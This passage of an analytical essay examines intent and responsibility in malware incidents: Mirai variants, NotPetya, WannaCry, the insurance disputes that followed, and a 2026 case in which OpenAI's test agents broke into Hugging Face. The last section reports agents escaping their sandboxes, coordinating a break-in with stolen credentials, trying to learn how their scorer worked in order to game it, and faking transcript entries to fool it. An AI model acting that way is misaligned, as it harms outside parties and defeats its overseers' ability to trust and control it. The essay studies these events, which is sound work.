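(Mirai may not have been the only source of the traffic. Only 71 per cent of the addresses that attacked Dyn matched the telescope's list, compared with 96 per cent for the attack on Krebs.)

### The Deutsche Telekom outage: damage that nobody ordered

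In late November 2016 a Mirai variant disabled home routers used by customers of the German company Deutsche Telekom. Its operator had added a way to break in through CWMP, the protocol internet providers use to manage customers' routers remotely. The telescope first recorded Mirai probes for this flaw on 26 November.

The failure of the German routers is usually explained as a side effect of the attempt to infect them. Antonakakis and colleagues say that the exploit led to the outage and that the company's routers had a flaw the botnet could spread through. They do not discuss whether the routers failed because Mirai infected them or because it tried and could not. Either way, the damage came from the part of the program that spreads it and required no attack command.

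The new method did work elsewhere, pushing the number of infected devices to its peak of 600,000. European providers such as Eircom and TalkTalk appeared among the ten most heavily infected networks, but had dropped down the list again by 10 December. Deutsche Telekom could patch its routers quickly because it had a system for updating them automatically.

The operator had good reason to infect those routers but no reason to break them, since a dead router cannot take part in an attack. In this respect the outage resembles the overload Morris caused. If an American court applied the CFAA's current tiers, it would treat the break-ins as intentional, and the dispute would be about whether the operator recklessly ignored the risk that the routers would fail. Testing the exploit on one of the company's routers first would probably have revealed the problem.

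Police arrested a suspect in February 2017. The technical evidence in the Mirai study does not identify a single botnet as responsible, because at least two of the largest groups, 2 and 7, scanned for the router flaw. It does show that the original authors did not write the part that did the damage, since their code guessed passwords and the router exploit was added later. In the Dyn attack, the operators appear to have used the authors' code largely unchanged, and the harm followed from the orders the operators gave.

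### The descendants: Aisuru and Kimwolf

Criminals were still building on the code almost ten years later. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported on one group of defendants who had built botnets on it, and others later did the same. On 19 March 2026, American authorities seized servers and domains used by four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, while police in Canada and Germany acted against suspected operators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reports that some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, nearly fifty times the size of the 2016 attack on Krebs.

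Kimwolf's descent from Mirai is fairly well supported. Elliott Peterson, who works for the Defense Department's criminal investigators, obtained source code from a Kimwolf command server under a search warrant. In *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*, Peterson (2026) swears that Kimwolf is a Mirai variant, built on or evolved from the code published in 2016. He does not show how the two programs compare, but he led the FBI's investigation of Mirai, and few people know the original program better.

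Kimwolf's relation to Aisuru is close but less clear. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) and CyberScoop call Kimwolf a variant of Aisuru, and Krebs adds that someone used Aisuru to seed it in October 2025. Seeding a botnet means using machines that are already infected to start a new one, which links the two operations but does not prove that the programs share code, although "variant" implies that they do. If Kimwolf descends from both Mirai and Aisuru, the simplest explanation is that Aisuru descends from Mirai too. Peterson's statement alone does not establish this, because Kimwolf's programmers could have taken code from two sources.

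Kimwolf spread in a way that the 2016 version could not. A home router normally protects the devices behind it by blocking uninvited connections. According to the newsletter CyberMaterial, Kimwolf's operators reached those devices by exploiting residential proxy networks, which relay strangers' traffic through devices inside people's homes. The security company Synthient disclosed the flaw on 2 January 2026. The disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but other botnets then copied the method.

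#### How large Kimwolf was

Reports that Kimwolf infected more than two million devices are plausible but not firmly established. CyberMaterial gives that figure for Android TV devices without explaining where it came from. A Justice Department statement reprinted by Alaska Native News (2026) says only that there were over a million. Akamai estimates one to four million for Aisuru and Kimwolf together, and in March 2026 the Justice Department counted just over three million for all four botnets.

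Messages quoted in the affidavit allow a rough check. An account that Peterson attributes to Kimwolf's main operator said that 28 per cent of its pool was in the United States and that there were "over 700K ips there". Those figures imply a pool of about 2.5 million internet addresses, but the first Mirai study found that addresses can far outnumber devices. The same problem may explain the much higher figure of 36.6 million in an email that the operator allegedly drafted for Peterson, though that figure may simply have been a boast.

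#### Evidence against an operator

Canadian police arrested Jacob Butler, a 23-year-old from Ottawa, on 20 May 2026. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that he faces charges in Canada and one count in the United States that carries a maximum sentence of ten years. Butler had denied any involvement when Krebs interviewed him, and no court had tested the affidavit's allegations when prosecutors unsealed it.

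The affidavit relies on records that a worm like Witty would never have produced. Kimwolf's command server logged thousands of attack orders, and victims confirmed attacks at the same dates and times. The server also logged the internet addresses from which administrators connected. These belonged to services that hide a user's location, but some were also used to log in to two accounts on the chat service Discord at around the same time. On other days, somebody used those accounts from an address assigned to Butler's home. Peterson also cites two people who identified Butler as Kimwolf's operator. One of them claimed to have conspired with him, and Peterson warns that this person may be biased by worry about their own guilt.

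The chain connects Butler more directly to the server than to the individual attacks. The self-described conspirator said that Butler ordered many attacks himself and also sold access to others, so one person did not choose all of the 25,000 or more commands attributed to Kimwolf. Peterson describes a team and alleges that two others, identified by their nicknames, also helped develop the botnet.

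Even here, the machines did not always behave as the operators wanted. In January 2026, someone writing from the account that Peterson attributes to Butler complained of a design mistake, because each DDoS attack ruined the connections that the operators were selling as proxies. The writer was thinking of removing the attack functions.

After the seizures in March, security experts told Peterson that Kimwolf was running again and attacking targets around the world, though with less traffic than before. It now received its orders through Tor, a network that hides a server's location, which will make it harder for investigators to find another command server and read its logs.

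## NotPetya: a state operation whose damage went far beyond Ukraine

On 27 June 2017, the day before Ukraine's Constitution Day, a worm began destroying data on computers across the country. Within hours it had also hit the Danish shipping company Maersk, a large American drug maker and a group of hospitals in Pennsylvania. Researchers called it NotPetya because it looked like Petya, an existing ransomware program (software that encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key). The American and British governments concluded that Russian military intelligence released it, and most analysts agree. Analysts still disagree about whether the attackers wanted the damage outside Ukraine, accepted it or failed to foresee it.

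NotPetya's operators made their choices before and during a release that lasted about three hours, whereas Mirai's operators ordered each attack. After the release, the copies of NotPetya followed built-in rules, so evidence about the operators' intent has to come from the code and how they released it.

### The release through M.E.Doc

The attackers got in through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies use to send tax information to the Ukrainian government. According to *The MeDoc Connection*, a report by Cisco's Talos security researchers, 80 per cent of Ukrainian businesses used it. The program's maker gave Cisco's investigators its logs and code, so the worm's release is well documented.

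Preparations had begun by April. *Analysis of TeleBots cunning backdoor* (2017), by the Slovak antivirus company ESET, identifies three M.E.Doc updates, issued on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June, that contained a back door. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) of six Russian officers dates the last update to 21 June. The back door let the attackers collect information from a customer's computer and run programs on it. It contacted M.E.Doc's update server every two minutes, so its traffic looked like an ordinary check for updates.

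On the morning of 27 June, somebody logged in to that server with an administrator's stolen password and redirected its traffic to a machine in France, which sent NotPetya to the computers that connected. Errors in the server's log show that the redirection ran from 9:12 to 12:31 UTC. By 12:33 the attacker had restored the original settings, and that evening someone wiped the French machine.

Cisco Talos concluded that every installation of NotPetya had come through M.E.Doc. Early reports of infected emails probably arose because some of the first victims had also received unrelated malware by email. Each computer that fetched NotPetya from the French machine could start its own chain of infections, so the outbreak had no single starting point.

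### How it moved through company networks

Once on one machine, NotPetya could spread to others in two ways. It could copy logins from that machine's memory and use them, with standard Windows administration tools, to run itself on any machine that accepted them. It could also exploit flaws in Windows file sharing, using two attack programs, EternalBlue and EternalRomance. According to *Summary* (Fry and Rebo, 2020), an article on the later criminal charges, the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed both programs and a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked them.

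Microsoft had fixed the flaws in March 2017, but a patched computer would still accept a valid login that the worm had stolen elsewhere. The worm could therefore spread from one unpatched machine, or one running M.E.Doc, to many patched ones. Roel Schouwenberg, a security researcher, argues in Vice's *NotPetya ushered in a new era of malware* that the worm spread mostly through stolen logins and would have spread nearly as well without EternalBlue.

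After trying to spread, each copy encrypted dozens of types of files and restarted the computer. It then showed a fake Windows disk check while it encrypted the disk.

In its first analysis, published on 30 June, ESET (2017) found that NotPetya used EternalBlue only against addresses on the local network. It did not search the internet for victims. ESET also found that the affected companies in other countries were connected to branches or business partners in Ukraine through virtual private networks (VPNs), which join distant offices into one internal network.

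Suppose a manufacturer has 20 computers in Kyiv and 3,000 elsewhere, all joined by a VPN. One computer in Kyiv runs M.E.Doc, and an administrator from head office has recently logged in to it to fix a fault. The worm finds his login in memory and can use it to enter every computer he manages, whether in Kyiv or Chicago.

The worm could reach organisations with no office in Ukraine, such as Heritage Valley Health System, the hospital group in Pennsylvania. The US Department of Justice alleges that the worm arrived through a connection to another organisation it had already infected, then spread using logins it stole from the hospitals. The first infection there came at 11:23 Universal Time, a little over two hours after the release began. The French machine kept sending out copies for about another hour. No public evidence shows whether the attackers knew by then that the worm had left Ukraine.

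Cisco Talos recorded no newly infected organisations outside the hours of the release. A computer that NotPetya had encrypted could not infect others, which may be why the worm stopped spreading between organisations so soon.

### What it cost

Prosecutors put the losses of three victims at nearly $1 billion. FedEx spent about $400 million after the worm hit its Dutch subsidiary TNT Express, a large American drug company spent more than $500 million, and the hospital operator Heritage Valley spent more than $2 million. For about a week, Heritage Valley's hospitals lost access to systems used for surgery, radiology and cardiology.

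The often-repeated figure of $10 billion is an estimate for the whole world, and it is much harder to check. It came from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, formerly President Trump's homeland security adviser, confirmed to the magazine *Wired* in 2018. In an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and researcher, tried to find the parts of this total and could trace less than half of it:

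| Victim | Loss traced by Johansmeyer |
|---|---|
| Merck | $1.7 billion |
| Saint-Gobain, Mondelez, Reckitt Benckiser, Nuance and others | $1.3 billion |
| FedEx | $1 billion |
| Ukraine as a whole | Up to $560 million |
| Maersk | $300 million |
| Total | About $4.9 billion |

Even this total is uncertain. Using the prosecutors' figure for FedEx would lower it to about $4.3 billion. The indictment also puts the loss of a drug company, almost certainly Merck, at less than a third of the sum in the table. Part of the difference may be that prosecutors counted only the cost of response and recovery, while Johansmeyer used insurance data. He assumes that companies that published no figure lost little. If he is right, the $10 billion estimate is far too high; otherwise, the remaining losses may be spread across hundreds of firms. The Moscow Times (2018) reported a total of only $900 million.

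Maersk's loss is better documented. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware* puts it at 1.3 to 1.9 billion Danish kroner (roughly $200 million to $300 million) and reports disruption at 76 ports. Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs, according to its chairman, cited in Paganini's (2018) *UK Foreign Office Minister blames Russia for NotPetya massive ransomware attack*.

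The share of the damage that fell outside Ukraine depends on the measure. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an ESET estimate that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine, while other writers cite ESET as saying that 75 per cent of infections were there. But Ukraine's $560 million in losses is under 6 per cent of the $10 billion and about 11 per cent of the losses Johansmeyer traced. These figures are compatible if most victims were Ukrainian firms with modest losses and a few multinationals lost most of the money. The harm to Ukraine was still serious. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, puts it at about 0.5 per cent of the country's economic output for the year.

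### Why analysts thought the ransom demand was a disguise

Infected computers displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. Within about a day, two separate analyses found that paying could not recover the data.

Working ransomware creates a key on the victim's machine, encrypts that key so that only the attackers can read it, and displays the result as an "installation ID". The victim pays and sends in the ID, and the attackers recover the key from it. Kaspersky's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* reports that NotPetya's ID was random data with no key inside it, so the attackers could not have recovered the key from it even if they had wanted to. Suiche's *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware* independently reached the same conclusion, that NotPetya was a wiper (malware built to destroy data). ESET added that the key contained characters that the ransom screen would not accept.

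A broken payment scheme could also be the work of careless criminals. In its analysis of 30 June, ESET described some of the obstacles to recovering files as the attackers' "mistakes", but in its second report, four days later, it treated the damage as their aim. The attackers' history and methods strengthen the case that the ransom demand was a disguise. ESET linked them to a group that had wiped computers in Ukraine in December 2016 and had then added a demand for 222 bitcoins, about $250,000, which no victim was likely to pay. NotPetya's list of target file types closely resembled that of the group's earlier wiper. By using M.E.Doc so openly, the attackers also gave up a secret way into most Ukrainian businesses, which would be a strange choice if they were after $300 a machine. Cisco Talos judged with high confidence that the motive was destruction, not money.

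Suiche thought the disguise was meant for the press. ITWeb quotes him as saying the disguise drew attention to "some mysterious hacker group" and away from a state. The WannaCry ransomware outbreak six weeks earlier had made that story easy to believe.

### From a hacking group to a government

Private researchers linked NotPetya to a group before any Western government publicly blamed Russia. ESET (2016) had named the group TeleBots in December 2016 and thought it had evolved from the BlackEnergy group, which attacked Ukraine's energy industry in 2015. In June 2017 ESET connected TeleBots to NotPetya, partly because NotPetya's list of file types resembled the one in the group's old wiper, and partly because a back door the group used seemed to have reached victims through M.E.Doc's update server, as NotPetya had. Anyone with a copy of the wiper could have imitated its list, but the second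 link would have been harder to fake because it required access to the server or cooperation with someone who had access.

ESET did not say which government, if any, the group worked for. The CIA concluded in November 2017 that hackers at a technology centre of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had created the worm, according to TechTarget's *CIA attributes NotPetya attacks to Russian spy agency*, which relies on reporting by the *Washington Post*.

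Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia on 15 February 2018. Australia also attributed the worm to Russia. The British statement, the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, makes separate findings about who carried out the attack and who was answerable for it. The National Cyber Security Centre assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible. That is the highest level on the Centre's scale, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Foreign Office minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*. Ministers then judged, from this assessment and "the broader context", that the Kremlin was responsible.

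The Russian embassy in London replied that the accusation was "not backed by any evidence" (TASS, *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s accusations an attempt to demonize Russia*, 2018). The British statement indeed included no technical evidence. ESET and Cisco had published a lot about the attack, but their work did not establish that the GRU was behind it, so the public had to trust intelligence agencies on that point.

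### What the indictment alleges

In October 2020 a grand jury in Pennsylvania charged six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455. The US Department of Justice lists TeleBots and Sandworm among researchers' names for the unit, which connects ESET's group to a specific part of the Russian military. It also alleges much more about who did what:

| Officer | Alleged part in NotPetya |
|---|---|
| Yuriy Andrienko | Developed components, studied M.E.Doc beforehand, celebrated afterwards |
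| Petr Pliskin | The same, while leading a development team |
| Pavel Frolov | Developed components, studied M.E.Doc, helped write the code that spread through the leaked exploits |
| Sergey Detistov | Developed components, helped write the code that restarted computers and deleted logs |
| Anatoliy Kovalev | None specified; accused of sending deceptive emails in other operations |
| Artem Ochichenko | None specified; accused over the 2018 Winter Olympics and Georgia |

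Fry and Rebo note that each defendant faces every count. Kovalev and Ochichenko therefore face charges over NotPetya as alleged members of the wider conspiracy, though prosecutors do not claim that either wrote any of the malware. The passages on NotPetya attribute both redirecting the update server and approving the release to "the Conspirators", without identifying the individuals responsible.

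Prosecutors allege that the officers designed the worm to spread automatically to "connected networks belonging to other victims", and that this is why it disabled computers abroad. They describe the conspirators as acting regardless of the consequences for innocent parties, which sounds like recklessness, but they charged them with intentional damage, the top tier of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

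The two can be reconciled because NotPetya, unlike the Morris worm, carried a payload that, if the allegations are true, was meant to ruin every machine it ran on. Prosecutors can argue that its authors intended the damage wherever the code went, even if none of them had heard of Heritage Valley. A defence lawyer might answer that they intended to damage only the Ukrainian machines. None of the six defendants is known to have stood trial, so no court has ruled on the question.

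### Miscalculation, indifference or punishment

In its first analysis, ESET suggests that the attackers "underestimated" how well the worm would spread and that it went out of control as a result. The evidence ESET gives immediately afterwards, a hidden program on M.E.Doc's server, helps explain how the attackers got in but not how far they expected the worm to spread. Maschmeyer presents ESET's remark as forensic evidence of a loss of control, but the remark is too weakly supported for that.

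An earlier attack provides a better argument that the attackers miscalculated. On 18 May 2017 they used M.E.Doc to release ransomware called XData, which also spread inside networks with stolen logins. Maschmeyer counts only 134 victims. ESET hypothesizes that M.E.Doc had issued a clean update the day before, which the attackers had not expected and which removed the back door from most customers' computers. (Maschmeyer mistakenly applies this point to NotPetya.) If the attackers treated XData as a trial, it would have led them to badly underestimate how far NotPetya would spread, because NotPetya started from many more machines and also used the leaked exploits. Morris made a similar error when he guessed how often copies of his worm would encounter each other.

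But XData was also a warning to them, because this kind of code had already spread to Russia. An early count that Maschmeyer cites put 91 per cent of XData's victims in Ukraine and about 3 per cent in Russia.

Maschmeyer's other evidence is BadRabbit, which the same group released in October 2017. Victims had to click on a fake software update to install it, its encryption was reversible, and it hit only about 200 targets. He interprets these changes as an attempt to correct NotPetya's mistakes. That is plausible, though he also dates the start of work on BadRabbit to around September 2016, so its makers may have chosen some of these features before NotPetya spread. If they were trying to protect Russia, they failed, because 65 per cent of the victims were there. His account also supports a general theory, which Healey (2022) disputes, that covert cyber operations must trade speed, intensity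 and control against one another.

The British and American governments called the attack reckless and indiscriminate, which implies that the attackers accepted the risk to others. The code fits this description. Restricting the exploit to local addresses kept NotPetya from attacking random machines on the internet but did not confine it to Ukraine. Schouwenberg says there is no evidence that the attackers tried to limit it to Ukrainian organisations. Stuxnet's makers, by contrast, had written detailed checks to restrict the sabotage to one kind of plant.

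The back door makes it harder to deny that the attackers were indifferent to whom they harmed. Every organisation doing business in Ukraine has an identification number, called an EDRPOU, and the back door sent these numbers in with each request. The attackers could therefore tell which company a computer belonged to before deciding whether to send it NotPetya. The indictment alleges that they looked up some of the companies by number. Cisco found signs that the update server had been redirected in the same way on 22 June, so the attackers may have had a list of companies five days before the attack.

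The attackers could easily have written a filter that withheld the worm from the Ukrainian branches of foreign firms. This would have closed an obvious route abroad, though a Ukrainian company could still have passed the worm to a foreign partner. The attackers may have spared some organisations, but outsiders cannot check because someone wiped the French machine. If they did use a filter, the worm still reached enough foreign companies to cause billions of dollars of damage.

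Schouwenberg prefers a third possibility, that NotPetya was a show of force or a kind of economic sanction against companies doing business in Ukraine. Cisco Talos also counted organisations that chose to do business with Ukraine among the targets. The choice of M.E.Doc fits this explanation and an attack on Ukraine alone equally well. A foreign company would normally need the program only if it dealt with the Ukrainian tax system, but the program was also on 80 per cent of Ukraine's business networks, which made it an obvious choice for anyone who wanted to disrupt the country's economy.

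Other facts count against punishment as the main aim. Punishment works only if the victims understand why they are suffering, and the attackers had disguised their worm as ordinary crime. They may have expected companies to work out the motive, and Cisco did soon advise firms to treat systems in Ukraine with extra caution. The damage in Russia is harder to explain. NotPetya hit the state oil company Rosneft and the bank Sberbank, among others. Irregular Warfare Initiative puts the harm to Russia at perhaps $245 million. That figure depends on an assumption it admits is arbitrary, but any sizeable loss there is hard to reconcile with the theory that the attackers chose their foreign victims.

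(Schouwenberg also suspects that they included EternalBlue partly to embarrass the NSA. They hardly needed that reason, because WannaCry had just shown how effective the exploit was.)

The attackers' mental state probably differed by victim. They meant to destroy data at Ukrainian companies. They must have been nearly certain that a program used by most businesses in Ukraine would also carry the worm into the local offices of foreign firms. Under the Model Penal Code, that is knowledge, even if they did not care about those firms. They seem to have been reckless about those firms' headquarters and factories abroad, since the worm used any login it could find and the attackers knew how company networks are built. The Russian losses suggest that they misjudged the scale, but that would not make them less reckless, because someone can consciously accept a risk and still underestimate it. Schouwenberg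 is right that only the operation's plans could settle the matter.

### WannaCry

WannaCry began spreading on 12 May 2017 and also used EternalBlue, but against machines anywhere on the internet. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns North Korean actor for WannaCry attacks* reports 300,000 infected computers in 150 countries and attributes the attack to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team.

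Unlike NotPetya, WannaCry contained what became known as a kill switch. Each copy first tried to contact an unregistered web address and stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, saw the address in the code and registered it that day, which halted most new infections before he realised what he had done. The makers may have intended the check as an emergency stop, or as a way to detect a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated, because researchers often set these up to answer every request a program makes. The switch is therefore weak evidence that the makers wanted to be able to stop the worm.

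Some researchers have suggested that WannaCry got out before its makers had finished it. The main evidence is that its payment system could not reliably match payments to victims, because a bug gave most of them the same few bitcoin addresses. But criminals also choose to release badly made software, and no direct evidence of the makers' plans seems to be public. A faulty ransom scheme was a sign of disguise in NotPetya but of poor programming in WannaCry, so in both cases analysts needed evidence beyond the fault itself.

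### Who paid: the insurance disputes

The attribution to Russia gave insurers a reason to refuse payment. Many commercial property policies cover damage to data but exclude losses from "hostile or warlike action" by a government. Mondelez, the American food company, claimed more than $100 million from its insurer, Zurich, which cited this exclusion and refused to pay. Mondelez sued in Illinois in 2018. They settled on confidential terms during the trial in 2022, so the court never decided what the exclusion meant.

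Merck's dispute, over about $1.4 billion of property cover, went further through the courts. A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021, finding that the company could reasonably have understood the exclusion to mean traditional warfare. Insurers had known for years that states carried out cyberattacks and had not changed the wording. An appeals court agreed in May 2023, holding that the exclusion required military action to be involved in some way and did not extend to an attack on a commercial supplier of accounting software. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

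On this reading, the insurers would have lost even if they had proved conclusively that GRU officers wrote and released the worm. They also had to show that the policy excluded this kind of government act, and they failed to do so. Under different policy wording, the case could have depended on attribution. A court would then have had to decide whether an intelligence agency's "almost certainly", with the evidence withheld, was enough to defeat a $1.4 billion claim.

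Insurers have since tried to settle this in advance. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London told its members to exclude certain losses caused by state-backed cyberattacks from standalone cyber policies, starting in March 2023. Each policy also had to state how the insurer and policyholder would decide whether a state was responsible.

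## The AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its servers. Five days later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face.

The agents were separate runs of two models and did not copy themselves, so they were not a worm. Investigators still had to find out who was behind the attack, what the attacker wanted and what it did without orders. Governments took nearly eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya. In this case, the source was known a week after the attack ended, and the argument since then has been about what the agents were trying to do and how much the people who ran the test are to blame.

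### What Hugging Face could work out alone

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials (passwords and access keys) and moved through several clusters of internal servers over a weekend. The company's monitoring, which uses AI to sort alerts, flagged the break-in. The company then had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse. The commercial AI models it tried first refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

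The log recorded thousands of small actions spread over many short-lived sandboxes, and Hugging Face correctly concluded that an AI agent system had run the whole operation. It did not explain publicly how it had ruled out a person steering the agents. It also did not know which model they used. The models' maker had reduced their safeguards for a test, but Hugging Face suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or a downloadable one without any. Either would suggest that an attacker had deliberately chosen to use an AI.

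Hugging Face later told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up a clue to the source, the name of one of OpenAI's servers. It is unclear whether anyone had noticed the name by 16 July. The name alone would not have proved the source, because an outsider might have hijacked the server. It is also still unclear whether the machine that launched Witty had been hijacked.

### How OpenAI discovered that it was responsible

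According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI staff to unexpected behaviour by agents taking ExploitGym, the hacking test, inside the company's own network. These particular actions had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and staff saw no connection.

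OpenAI found the link the next day. The agents had been storing files in somebody's account on another company's service, and the files included Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two after a break-in on its own systems (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

The shared credentials did not prove that the agents were responsible, because the agents had started with credentials that people had accidentally exposed on the internet, where a second intruder could have found them too. But Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the server name, which made a coincidence very unlikely, and OpenAI could check its records of the test runs.

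On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model". A week later it described the second as an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. OpenAI also said on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Judging by the August report, this gives the team too much credit, because the alert of 19 July was about something else and OpenAI made the connection only with Hugging Face's help.

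### How long the attack lasted

The reported length of the attack ranges from under 13 hours to more than two months because the accounts measure different things. Times in the table are in UTC.

| Period | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first related behaviour in training to the break-in | 8 May | 11 July | Nine weeks |
| From the agents' first internet access in this test to the end of the attack | 8 July | 13 July | About five days |
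| Actions that Hugging Face reconstructed | 9 July, 02:28 | 13 July, 14:14 | Four and a half days |
| Agents inside Hugging Face's systems | 11 July, about 04:40 | 13 July | About two and a half days |
| From running code on one worker to administrator access on several clusters | 11 July | 12 July | Under 13 hours |

The figures of two and a half and four and a half days both come from Hugging Face's own timeline, published in late July and quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The agents spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days because Hugging Face also recovered logs from a code sandbox the agents used, so it could see what they did before they got in.

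According to the daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents took 4,914 of the often-quoted 17,600 actions, or 28 per cent, on 9 and 10 July, before they reached Hugging Face's internal servers. The total therefore includes the preparations for the attack. OpenAI says that during the attack itself, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

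### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour: two from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

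An agent here means one run of a model, with one test task and a limited budget. OpenAI started tens of thousands of them from 7 July, each in its own sandbox and supposedly unable to contact the others. But they all installed software from the same internal store, where agents found they could leave notes for one another. Some also exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were runs of the research prototype, and the rest were runs of GPT-5.6 Sol.

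No person started the attack, but some of the agents organised it. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them on the board. Early the next morning it found a way to extract private data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of other agents abandoned their own projects to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part. Several assigned jobs to the rest, and one built a channel for sending commands to the servers they had taken over. In a botnet, such a channel would point to a human operator, but here the commands came from other agents.

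The attack ended partly by luck. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but think some outside process killed them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, for reasons related to the test's design. Hugging Face instead concluded that the entire intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions, as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI had said much the same on 21 July.

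Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to attack a program through a known flaw. The agent proves it succeeded by handing in a "flag", a piece of hidden data. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw does not give access to the flag. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

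Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could calculate the flag for any task. But they had also concluded from reading the paper that describes ExploitGym that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't got its flag in the intended way. On an impossible task, the correct flag was useless unless they could also fool the scorer. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other runs of the test, which might show how the scoring worked.

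As the investigators understand it, OpenAI had not set up any check on how an agent obtained its flag, so the scorer the agents worried about did not exist. They could have passed by submitting the flags they had already calculated, and did not need to attack Hugging Face even to cheat.

To study motive, the investigators had an AI model tag the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 with an interest in the scorer and 89 with an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so most had both. When limited to one main motive per agent, it tagged the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these tags carefully, and they warn that the two motives are often hard to separate.

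OpenAI's report, published the same day, still describes an attempt to steal solutions. The investigators' account is better supported because it explains why agents that already had the answers kept going. But it describes only the most common motive among hundreds of agents, some of which had just a vague hope of finding something useful. The first agent to run commands on Hugging Face's servers had reasoned that logs there might contain something new, even if every earlier run had failed.

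Some agents also deliberately risked failing their own tasks, for instance by crashing the program they were supposed to attack, so that others could learn from the result. An agent trying only to pass its own test would have had no reason to do this. About a fifth of the 100 agents mentioned helping their peers. By then, the task OpenAI had given an agent was a poor guide to what the agent was doing.

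### What a record of reasoning adds

Investigators usually have to infer from code, logs or later testimony whether someone knew they were breaking a rule. Spafford could tell from the Morris worm that its author meant to get into other people's computers, but not why. But the agents' transcripts contain what they wrote as they acted. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, and carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

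These passages correct an early report in Fortune (2026), which said in late July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The magazine also quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and his remark has held up better. One agent obtained a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's servers, but held back on ethical grounds, although it kept using stolen credentials.

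The transcripts also let investigators distinguish one agent from another. At least one refused to join, calling the activity malicious. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset from a hijacked account, and a third vetoed this because it would amount to manipulating a person. The agent that objected appears to be the one that found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way in. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

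### Why the record can mislead

About 7 per cent of the transcripts contain at least one entry that an agent faked, so that the recorded command or result differs from what really happened. The investigators found only obvious small tests, but they could easily have missed a more skilful fake. Judging by their reasoning, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer. They seem to have assumed that it would not read their chains of thought, which they showed no interest in altering. The agents' stated reasons may therefore be more reliable than their recorded actions, whereas the reverse is true in most investigations.

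Most transcripts are missing some of the agent's activity, often because its sandbox had reset. The collection covers a little over 90 per cent of what agents did on the board.

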